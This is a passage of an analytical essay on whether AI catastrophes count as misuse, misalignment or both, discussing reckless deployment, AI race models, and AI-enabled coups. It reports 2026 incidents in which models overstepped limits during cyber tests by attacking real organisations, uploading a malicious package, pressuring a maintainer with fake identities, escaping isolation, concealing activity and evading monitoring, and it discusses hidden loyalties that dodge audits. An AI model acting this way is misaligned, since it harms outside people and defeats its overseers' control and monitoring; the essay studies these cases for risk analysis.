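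This tree has no separate branch for recklessness. Suppose a developer releases a system with a 10% chance of being misaligned, and it does turn out to be misaligned. On one reading, the developer failed to recognise the misalignment, since it thought the system was probably fine. This puts the reckless developer in the same category as a careful team that the system deceived. On another reading, suspecting misalignment is enough to count as recognising it, so the deployment was voluntary. Critch and Krueger lean towards the second reading, because their example of an involuntary release begins with developers who merely "suspect" that their system is prepotent and misaligned.

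The voluntary branch has three examples, which Critch and Krueger label indifference, malice and confusion. The indifferent developers pursue values that will inevitably cause extinction as a side effect, so their fault is closer to oblique intent than to recklessness. The confused developers choose to deploy because they accept bad moral arguments, which may come from an AI system. The malicious organisation in the table wants to hurt its enemies but not to die along with them, so its fault towards everyone else is recklessness.

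ARCHES defines misalignment by whether humanity survives, so an AI that exterminated humanity on its operator's orders would count as misaligned. The operator-based definition would class this case as misuse alone, because the AI obeyed its operator. Figures based on the ARCHES categories would therefore include some catastrophes in which no AI disobeyed.

### Where reckless deployment gets counted

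The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies worst-case risks from AI, summarises its longer report on misuse in *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024). The summary counts "reckless deployment without adequate safeguards" as misuse, alongside intentional harm such as building AI-enabled weapons. If used as a definition, that phrase could well include a company that rushes out a misaligned system and loses control of it.

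The full report, Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, has a narrower boundary. It covers catastrophes whose main cause is human decision-making and leaves out those that AI brings about by working "in ways that clearly and directly go against the decisions of its operators". The first question in Martin's outcome tree is whether an existential catastrophe occurs that does not result from a takeover by unaligned AI, so a reckless release that ends in AI takeover is outside the report's scope. The summary can be read the same way, since it also contrasts human decisions with AI systems that act against human interests, and describes its cases as harmful "even when technically aligned".

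Many reckless releases fall within Martin's boundary. In one of his scenarios, "Misaligned Metrics", competing companies rush profitable but unreliable AI into everyday use with little oversight. Errors in medicine, social work and diplomacy follow, and society becomes less able to govern itself. Martin also allows for systems that are only "pseudo-aligned", so misuse in his sense can involve misaligned AI as long as the AI does not openly turn on its operators.

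Estimates of AI takeover use a different criterion. They normally count any scenario in which AI systems end up in control, however careless the people who released them were. Koessler and Schuett likewise describe a takeover by power-seeking AI under accidents, without considering whether the developer foresaw it.

Suppose an analyst believes (with invented numbers) that there is a 4% chance of a takeover caused by a reckless release, a 5% chance of any other AI takeover, and a 3% chance of any other misuse catastrophe. If at most one of these can happen, the total is 12%. A colleague who counts reckless releases as misuse reports 7% for misuse, and another who counts every takeover as misalignment reports 9% for misalignment. Their figures add up to 16% because both include reckless releases. If the first colleague instead follows Martin's boundary and the second considers only takeovers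 by careful developers' systems, they report 3% and 5%, and the 8% total omits reckless releases.

### Misconfigured tests at Anthropic

Several incidents in 2026 gave people real cases to label. In July, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into the computer systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic and the firm that built the tests had told each model to find a piece of data hidden on a simulated network. They had switched off the usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do. In the prompts, they told each model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company noticed.

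Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise and continued the attack. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model stopped when it concluded its target was real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

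Anthropic changed how it classified these events within six weeks. On 30 July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that lets a model use tools and take actions.) A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both operational security and alignment. On 9 September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic judged the conduct misaligned.

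Anthropic at first relied mainly on the models' written reasoning, in which they often described the internet as a simulation. The later investigation tested whether that belief explained their behaviour. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. When the evidence that the environment was real was made clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behaviour did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. This is good evidence of what Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and a good reason not to classify an incident by the AI's own account of it.

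Anthropic's other finding was "recklessness", meaning that the models kept trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. The word here describes the AI rather than people, so searching incident reports for it will turn up misaligned systems as well as careless companies.

The people in this case were at most negligent, because nobody at either company wanted the break-ins or knew about the open connection. Anthropic concedes that checking the connection beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. But a mixed case requires people to have at least recklessly accepted the harm, so this one counts as misalignment alone.

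### A government test with the safeguards off

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately left the internet connection on during its tests. It also switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters to measure the models' full capabilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran the tests 122 times on seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

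In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

In its first report, AISI called the behaviour "unsanctioned" and acknowledged that its own choices had partly enabled it. AISI (2026) named alignment failures as a contributing cause in a follow-up post in October. It defined alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits people have given it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

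Other commentators focused on the testers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies" with the safety filters off. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again* that the year's incidents had different causes, but that in every case nobody was monitoring the tests. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research defended AISI's experiment as "good science and reasonable practice", though he too thought purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

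Missing instructions can't fully explain why Mythos 5 attacked outsiders. AISI had not told it to leave them alone, so it arguably broke no rule, and some faulty prompts made the task seem impossible without going beyond its scope. But the model also attacked outsiders in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in simulation for AISI. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, when they asked it directly, it replied that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

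AISI's degree of fault is harder to judge. It had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and admits it did not revisit that decision quickly enough. It also had some warning. In an earlier AISI analysis of cybersecurity tests, every model sometimes tried to cheat. On 21 July, four days before AISI's incident began, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and entered another company's systems. But cheating on a test is much less serious than deceiving strangers, and four days is little time to redesign a testing programme. AISI says it did not anticipate behaviour this extensive and severe. If so, "negligence" fits better than "recklessness", although someone who thinks the earlier warnings were clear enough could reasonably call it reckless.

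### The attack on Hugging Face

The escape that OpenAI disclosed began during tests of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet, and it ended in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. California alleges in its complaint that about 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets and appeared to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

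OpenAI calls the incident "misaligned model activity" and says that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge. California focuses on the company's conduct, alleging that OpenAI removed protections while it experimented, ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and put growth ahead of safety. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable".

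These two descriptions are compatible. California's case even depends on misalignment, because the state argues that OpenAI was well aware that its models often take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions" to complete their tasks. If a court accepts that argument, the attack was a mixed case, in which a company knowingly took a serious risk with systems that then departed from its intentions. If OpenAI did not know, and reasonably believed that its isolation would hold, the attack was misalignment alone, even though the agents' behaviour would be the same in both cases.

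California is suing OpenAI under a law against unfair business practices and the rules on public nuisance. It is seeking orders to stop the practices and penalties of $2,500 for each violation. The court may never settle the classification, because a judge could decide whether OpenAI broke those laws without deciding what "misaligned" means.

### From small incidents to catastrophes

The three cases show that human carelessness and misaligned conduct can combine, and that removing one of them is sometimes enough to prevent an incident. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. But OpenAI's environment was supposed to be isolated, and according to Anthropic's July account, the models got out through a previously unknown flaw. Precautions that work with one system may fail with a more capable one.

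A deployer's knowledge of a system can also depend on the system itself. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. In a larger disaster, a misaligned system could mislead its deployer in the same way. The deployer's decision would then be an honest error, though the same decision would have been reckless if the deployer had been better informed.

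The incidents do not show how often similar incidents happen. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as severe as its four, but many of those transcripts were not from cybersecurity tests. AISI's ten runs out of 122 came from difficult tasks under deliberately permissive conditions. Public disclosures are also incomplete. California says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, and had publicly disclosed only 27 of those cases.

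These incidents are also weak evidence about AI takeover. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to evade oversight, and no goal beyond the assigned task in its four incidents. An AI that cheats to finish an exercise has much less reason to seize power than one with lasting aims of its own. AISI's case is more worrying in this respect. When someone publicly challenged its code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, and one agent left messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. Concealment and coordination would both be useful in a takeover, though here the agents used them only to solve a test.

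In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models caused harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about predicting what they would do in a real one.

### Stolen and openly released weights

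So far, the careless parties have been organisations with staff who study alignment. People without that expertise could also obtain a capable system if somebody stole its weights or its developer published them. Critch and Krueger's examples of involuntary deployment include an accidental release, hackers who copy a system, and a military or terrorist group that takes one by force. Whoever obtains the system may not know that it is misaligned, or how powerful it is.

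A thief who took only the weights would get a less protected system than an ordinary customer gets. The models in Anthropic's July incidents still had their safety training, but they ran without the separate filters and monitoring that come with a public release. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. Someone running a stolen copy would have to build these protections, and a careless person might not bother.

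He could also make the system worse by training it further. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. In spring 2026, a review flagged more than 10% of the environments in Anthropic's own training mix for cheating, broken tasks or misconfiguration. An ordinary training run would not consist entirely of bad environments, so the experiment shows an extreme case, but it suggests that a model's good behaviour depends partly on quality control, which a careless owner may skip.

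Guest and colleagues recommend strong security for model weights so that reckless people cannot steal and deploy unsafe systems. They also recommend limiting the open release of the most powerful models, because malicious users could remove the safeguards. Martin also advises against open release, to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and hackers. Guest and colleagues further recommend that developers preserve their ability to change or withdraw a deployment if serious alignment problems emerge. A developer loses that ability once other people have copies of the weights. However, the case for restriction is weaker for someone who mainly fears states, as in Ngo's example.

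How a catastrophe is classified can depend on who runs the model and whether it is misaligned. If a terrorist steals an obedient model and attacks a city with it, the case is misuse alone. If the stolen model is misaligned and escapes him, the case is mixed, even if he didn't know it might escape. A start-up that downloads an openly released model, fails to test it and loses control of it is negligent, so the catastrophe counts as misalignment alone. Better security could prevent both of the terrorist's catastrophes. Estimates of its value should therefore include both the misuse it prevents and the misaligned systems it keeps away from people who cannot control them.

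## Races driven by fear of what a rival would do with AI

Someone may also deploy a poorly aligned system because they fear what a rival will do with AI if they wait. Physicists faced a similar dilemma in the 1940s. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that Edward Teller feared an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the American government to delay for more calculations and tests. Teller's team showed that this was improbable, but he and his colleagues kept worrying until after the first test in 1945. The government pressed on partly because it did not know how far Germany's bomb project had got. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

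If AI developers reason the same way, fear of misuse can lead to a misalignment catastrophe. Several mathematical models show when this would happen.

### A model of the race

Many of these models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

- Each team has a capability c, which can take any value from 0 to µ with equal probability.
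- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e is called enmity. At 0, the team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

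If µ is low, skill varies little between teams, so a team can gain a lot by cutting safety. Skill matters more as µ rises.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, all teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. They thought this ignorance was close to the real situation in 2013, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

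Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team, and a rival's victory is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the average gain is ε × se/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. That costs ε/n on average. The two are equal when

s = µ/(en)

This holds as long as µ is below en. Otherwise the gain never outweighs the loss, and every team chooses total safety. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

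With two teams and µ = 1, raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the risk from 0 to 0.375. At an enmity of 0.8, the race is worth 0.375 to each team on average, but it would be worth 0.6 if both chose total safety. The risk also rises with the number of teams. At an enmity of 0.5, it is 0 with two teams and 0.6 with five.

The result changes if every team knows every other team's capability. Suppose the second-best team trails the leader by Δ. To overtake, it must set its safety level slightly more than Δ below the leader's level, s, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is enmity. The two values are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without tempting the runner-up to undercut it. With a lead of 0.2, that level is 0.4 if enmity is 0.5, but only 0.2 if enmity is 1. If the lead is at least as large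 as e, the leader can take every precaution.

In a middle case, each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then cut the most corners, because they have little chance of winning otherwise. The table gives the probability of disaster for two teams with µ = 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
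|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.375 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Ignorance is always safest in this model. Which of the other two cases is more dangerous depends on the parameter values. If µ is 2 and enmity is 1, the risk is 0 under ignorance, 0.42 under full information and 0.33 in the third case.

### Reading enmity as fear of misuse

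Armstrong and colleagues do not say why a team would mind a rival's success, and their equations are the same for a company that would lose money and a government that expects to be conquered. Treating enmity as fear of misuse is therefore an interpretation of the model. In the simplest version of this interpretation, the rival's success would be as good as the team's own unless the rival used an obedient AI to do something as bad as a disaster, and e is the probability of that misuse. A team that puts this probability at 60% values the rival's success at 0.4.

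Some people's fear may be stronger than Armstrong and colleagues' model allows. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that reasoning similar to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" of AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes their comparison with the slogan. Anyone who took the slogan literally would have an enmity above 1, which the model leaves out.

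Fear of a rival's carelessness has much the same effect as fear of its aims. If the rival's safety level is only 0.5, its victory is worth at most 0.5 even to a team with no enmity towards it. A government may therefore cut safety work because it expects the other side to misuse AI, lose control of it, or both.

### Counting a disaster that fear of misuse caused

Two governments might each expect the other to use AI for conquest. If both cut safety work as a result, the winner's system could escape its control and take over. A forecaster should count this takeover once, under misalignment. Fear of misuse helped cause it, but the conquest both sides feared did not happen, so it adds nothing to the misuse total. If the winning government knew how serious the risk was, it was reckless, and the takeover is also a mixed case.

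Two different policies could have prevented this takeover. In the two-team race with µ = 1, an enmity of 0.8 and no information about capabilities, the risk of disaster is 0.375. If a treaty with inspections lowered enmity to 0.5, the risk would fall to 0. It would also fall to 0 if alignment research halved the speed that teams lose by taking precautions, because this has the same effect as doubling µ. Either policy alone would prevent 37.5 percentage points of risk, and both together would prevent the same 37.5 points. Someone comparing a diplomacy budget with a research budget should therefore credit both with preventing this disaster, but count it only once in the total.

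Reducing fear can also turn some of the risk of disaster into a risk of misuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one government has an 80% chance of misusing a successful AI and the other has none, but each fears the other equally. At an enmity of 0.8, the chance of disaster is 37.5%. The dangerous government has a 31.25% chance of winning safely, so the chance of misuse is 25%. If a summit then lowers both sides' enmity to 0.5 without changing their intentions, the risk of disaster disappears, but the dangerous government wins safely half the time and the chance of misuse rises to 40%. The total risk still falls, from 62.5% to 40%. It would have fallen further if the summit had also made the dangerous government less likely to misuse its AI.

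### Luck, secrecy and mistaken fears

In the original model, even the smallest advantage in score guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model. They call a race decisive if a small lead makes victory much more likely, and find that decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners brings a bigger reward.

This changes the conclusion about secrecy. Countries that can see each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart, in which case the weaker one competes less, or that they are close, in which case both cut safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the second effect outweighs the first only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise, it is safer for countries to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

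A race is more dangerous when the loser's system can cause a disaster too. This seems realistic for AI, since a company in second place may already be running powerful systems.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by quickly building more missiles. When it learned in 1961 that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The case shows that a rival's exaggerated claims can drive a race, though building more missiles is different from making them less safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their historical cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it independently.

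### Who cuts corners, the leader or the laggard

In Armstrong and colleagues' model with full information, close races are the most dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a more complicated answer with a model in which two states gain knowledge over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait.

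If enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little chance of winning even by cutting corners, the laggard waits. If it then catches up, it starts to compete and the risk rises. But if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on technology it does not understand well. Catching up then lowers the risk, because the laggard can compete using safer technology. Stafford and colleagues compare this laggard to a runner who is too far behind to win honestly but close enough to win by cheating. The leader may respond by taking more risk, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

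They also find that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Above about 20%, neither state uses that version until it has mastered the technology completely. Lowering the chance per attempt from 25% to 15% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. This resembles the "dangerous valley" that Guest and colleagues describe. Safety improvements are more likely to help when enmity is high, because the states are already deploying their riskiest technology. In this model, lower enmity never increases the risk.

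Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired 338 people, who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Safe development moved a player forward one step. Unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it increased the chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

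Players behaved no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices. They were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and also when they were behind, which fits the idea that fear of losing drives risk-taking. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after the data failed to support their preregistered hypotheses. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

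### Races between companies

Companies can get into the same kind of race without fearing what a rival would do with AI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety, with a large reward for being first. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, they devote more of them to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

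Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms expect to gain from the arrival of artificial general intelligence only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level they expect to lose, but they race anyway. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why some company leaders warn about AI and ask for regulation while they keep building it.

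The effect of limiting computing power depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AI development. With many firms, it also makes the result more dangerous, but with few firms it can make the result safer, because they spend part of the extra resources on safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

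These results matter for classification because the disaster looks the same from outside whether the firms raced for profit or out of fear of what a rival would do with AI. A race for profit can end in a reckless release and an AI takeover even if no firm fears misuse. Building trust in a rival's intentions would do little to stop such a race, since nobody doubted those intentions. Rules that bind every firm would help in both cases.

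Firms might also agree to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes two firms that can each pause, race or choose a speed in between. The risk of disaster grows as the more advanced firm's technology moves further beyond what is known to be safe. If the firms are equally advanced, they can sustain a joint pause while they are slightly beyond that point, but they race once they are far beyond it. An agreement to pause may therefore be easier to keep if it starts early.

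Secrecy makes such an agreement harder. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues had earlier found that keeping capabilities secret can make each team more cautious, but they noted that it also hinders the trust teams would need for an agreement.

### When states would rather pause

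Supporters of an AI race often argue that a country has to build advanced AI because its rivals will build it anyway. They assume that racing is the best choice whatever the rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by betraying the other even though both would be better off if neither did.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines that assumption. In the paper, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, based on surveys of experts, while a state that pauses has none. A state that pauses is less likely to win, but still can. There are four possible situations.

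- Safe harmony: both states pause, whatever the other does.
- Trust: each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- Subversion: the leader pauses, but the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races.
- Preemption: both states race.

The enmity scale used by Armstrong and colleagues, which runs from 0 to 1, can already express that a catastrophe may do more harm than a win does good, because low enmity means that a disaster would be much worse than a rival's victory. Roussel and colleagues nevertheless present this possibility as an advance on the earlier work. If W is the loss from a rival's safe victory and C is the harm from a catastrophe, both measured in units of a safe win, the equivalent enmity is W/(1 + C).

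Converted this way, their formulas give limits on how much enmity there can be before a pause fails. For two equally capable states, these limits depend on how much luck matters.

| | Both pause whatever the other does | Both pause only if they trust each other | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck plays a small part (σ = 0.1) | Enmity below 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.39 | Above 0.39 |
| Luck plays a larger part (σ = 0.2) | Enmity below 0.32 | 0.32 to 0.57 | Above 0.57 |

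An enmity of 0.39 means that, compared with winning safely, a catastrophe would be about 2.6 times as bad as a rival's victory. Many people would say human extinction is far worse than that. On these assumptions, a state that shared their view could rationally join a pause if it trusted its rival to do the same. The limits would be lower if racing carried less than a 15% risk of catastrophe, or if a pause left some risk.

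Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. Much of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024. But Rendall and colleagues, describing American policy in 2026, write that the Trump administration is seeking "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

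### The argument that racing defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the main assumptions used to justify racing to build superintelligence also imply that a race would be extremely dangerous. These assumptions are that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and want above all to survive.

The first danger is war. If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, China or Russia would have reason to attack an American project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. The United States could avoid this only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. But the argument for racing assumes that rivals understand the stakes, and they are unlikely to miss such a large project.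 They would think they could win only if the race were close, and then the United States might lose.

The next risk is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI able to defeat a superpower's military would also threaten the state that built it. They also think that a decisive advantage would require very rapid progress, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and that loss of control is most likely when progress is rapid. They do not estimate the probability of losing control.

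Even if a state won the race and kept control of its AI, the people in charge of it would have unprecedented power at home, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive that. A race to prevent a foreign dictatorship could then end in a domestic one, which would be a misuse catastrophe with an obedient AI.

They conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each would prefer that nobody raced, and would race only if it expected the other to, so an agreement with reliable inspections could be enough to prevent a race. Roussel and colleagues' results suggest that this conclusion is too general, because the same two states can be in either dilemma depending on how bad they think a rival's victory would be compared with a catastrophe. A government that believed its own project was safe, and feared its rival enough, would still prefer to race.

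Rendall and colleagues add that the United States may be racing against a country that is not racing back. They see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and note that the United States has loosened its controls on the export of advanced chips. Public behaviour is weak evidence of what a secretive government is planning. But if China is not racing, continued talk of a race by American officials may convince it that it has to start, and their mistaken fear would then have created the danger they wanted to prevent.

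### The case for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for racing in 2024, which Rendall and colleagues quote and answer. He argued that the risk of misalignment is itself a reason to get ahead, because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". In his view, a country with a lead has time for safety work that a country without one does not, such as extra work on alignment when AI is improving fastest. The leading country can then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

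The race model supports part of this. With full information, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity (Δ/e). At an enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.25, while a lead of 0.8 allows total safety. Even a neutral observer has reason to hope that the leader wins if the leader would take a 5% risk of disaster and the country in second place would take a 30% risk.

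But the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model receive their lead by chance, while a real country has to work for it. If a country gains its lead by cutting safety, it may lose the benefit of being ahead before it can use the extra time. Its rival can apply the same reasoning, and they cannot both be ahead. The lead may also be short, since several analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues expect espionage to erode it.

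Preferring to win is therefore not enough to justify racing. The table below uses invented numbers for a country with an enmity of 0.5 towards its rival. The last column gives the average value of the outcome to that country, counting its own safe victory as 1, the rival's safe victory as 0.5 and a disaster as 0.

| What happens | Chance that the country wins | Risk of disaster if it wins | Risk of disaster if the rival wins | Average value |
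|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races | 60% | 20% | 30% | 0.62 |
| It holds back, and so does the rival | 40% | 5% | 10% | 0.65 |
| It holds back, but the rival keeps hurrying | 40% | 5% | 30% | 0.59 |

In every row, the country would rather win than lose. Racing is still worse for it than both countries holding back, but better than holding back alone. The difference between racing and mutual restraint is larger for the rest of the world, since the overall chance of a disaster is 24% if the country races and 8% if both hold back. If racing raised the country's own risk to 10% instead of 20%, it would be worth 0.68 to the country and would beat both alternatives. So the dispute is mainly about how much safety a country gives up by hurrying, and whether its restraint would change what the rival does.

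Rendall and colleagues question whether the winner would use its lead to improve safety. Aschenbrenner assumed that the United States would make this a priority, but they see little sign that the current administration would. They also object that his argument requires China either to accept American terms without first going to war or to be disarmed without unacceptable losses. He worried that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, and they reply that an American monopoly on it could help a dictator in the United States.

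No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligent AI, so a country that finds a better way to align such systems has good reason to share it. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing alignment methods would make a rival's system less likely to escape, but it could also make that system more obedient to a government that plans to misuse it. A country that mainly fears its rival's carelessness should therefore be more willing to share than one that mainly fears its rival's aims.

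## People who seize power with AI that then escapes them

A government that wins an AI race, or a company that builds the winning system, also gains the means to seize power at home. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how one person or a small group might do this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, an AI strategy research institute. If the AI then keeps the power for itself, the coup involves both misuse and misalignment, and analysts may count it as a human takeover, an AI takeover or both.

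### How AI could replace a coup's supporters

Today, anyone who plans a coup needs other people. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explained that a military coup works by convincing soldiers that it has already succeeded, because everyone wants to be on the winning side. A plotter with a tenth of the army may win if he captures the radio stations, announces that the senior generals support him and meets no public resistance. But he still depends on people after he takes power. In Ghana, one military regime became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic government.

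Forethought describes three ways in which AI could end this dependence.

- Loyal workforces: a leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that answer to him alone. A president could do this openly, by insisting that military robots obey their commander-in-chief.
- Secret loyalties: an AI system appears to serve an institution but works for somebody else. A chief executive could order the company's AI systems to build this loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on until it reached the systems that control weapons.
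- Exclusive access: a few people keep for themselves an AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. They could use it to hack into an army's robots, or to build an army of their own in secret.

AI systems that obey one leader, secret loyalties, and exclusive access to advanced AI can reinforce one another. In one of Forethought's stories, Nathan Reeves runs a centralised American AI project and replaces its researchers with AI systems that obey only him. He fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, and his AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. No outside organisation has AI good enough to detect such loyalties. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

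All this would require AI far more capable than any that existed in 2025, when the report came out. But secret loyalties may already be hard to detect. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave small test models a hidden loyalty to one politician. Auditors who did not know whom the models served could hardly tell them from ordinary models.

A secret loyalty can easily be mistaken for misalignment. Reeves deliberately gave the robots a hidden goal, and they do what he wants when they surround the White House, so the coup is misuse alone. But the army that operates the robots never intended this, and an auditor who found the hidden goal might well report a misaligned system. A forecaster who relies on auditors' reports could then count the coup as misalignment, while a colleague who studies coups counts it as misuse.

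### Why plotters would make an AI takeover easier

According to Forethought, the plotters might also attempt a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be aligned with them. Such a coup might well succeed for a while, until the systems seized power themselves.

In an online discussion of the report, Finnveden argued that anyone who attempts a coup with AI is likely to make this very easy. His argument has four steps.

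1. Most people would oppose the coup.
2. The plotters therefore can't easily use people to control the AI while the coup is under way, because those people might refuse to help or expose the plot.
3. The plotters still need the AI to seize power for them, so they have to trust it with the means to do so.
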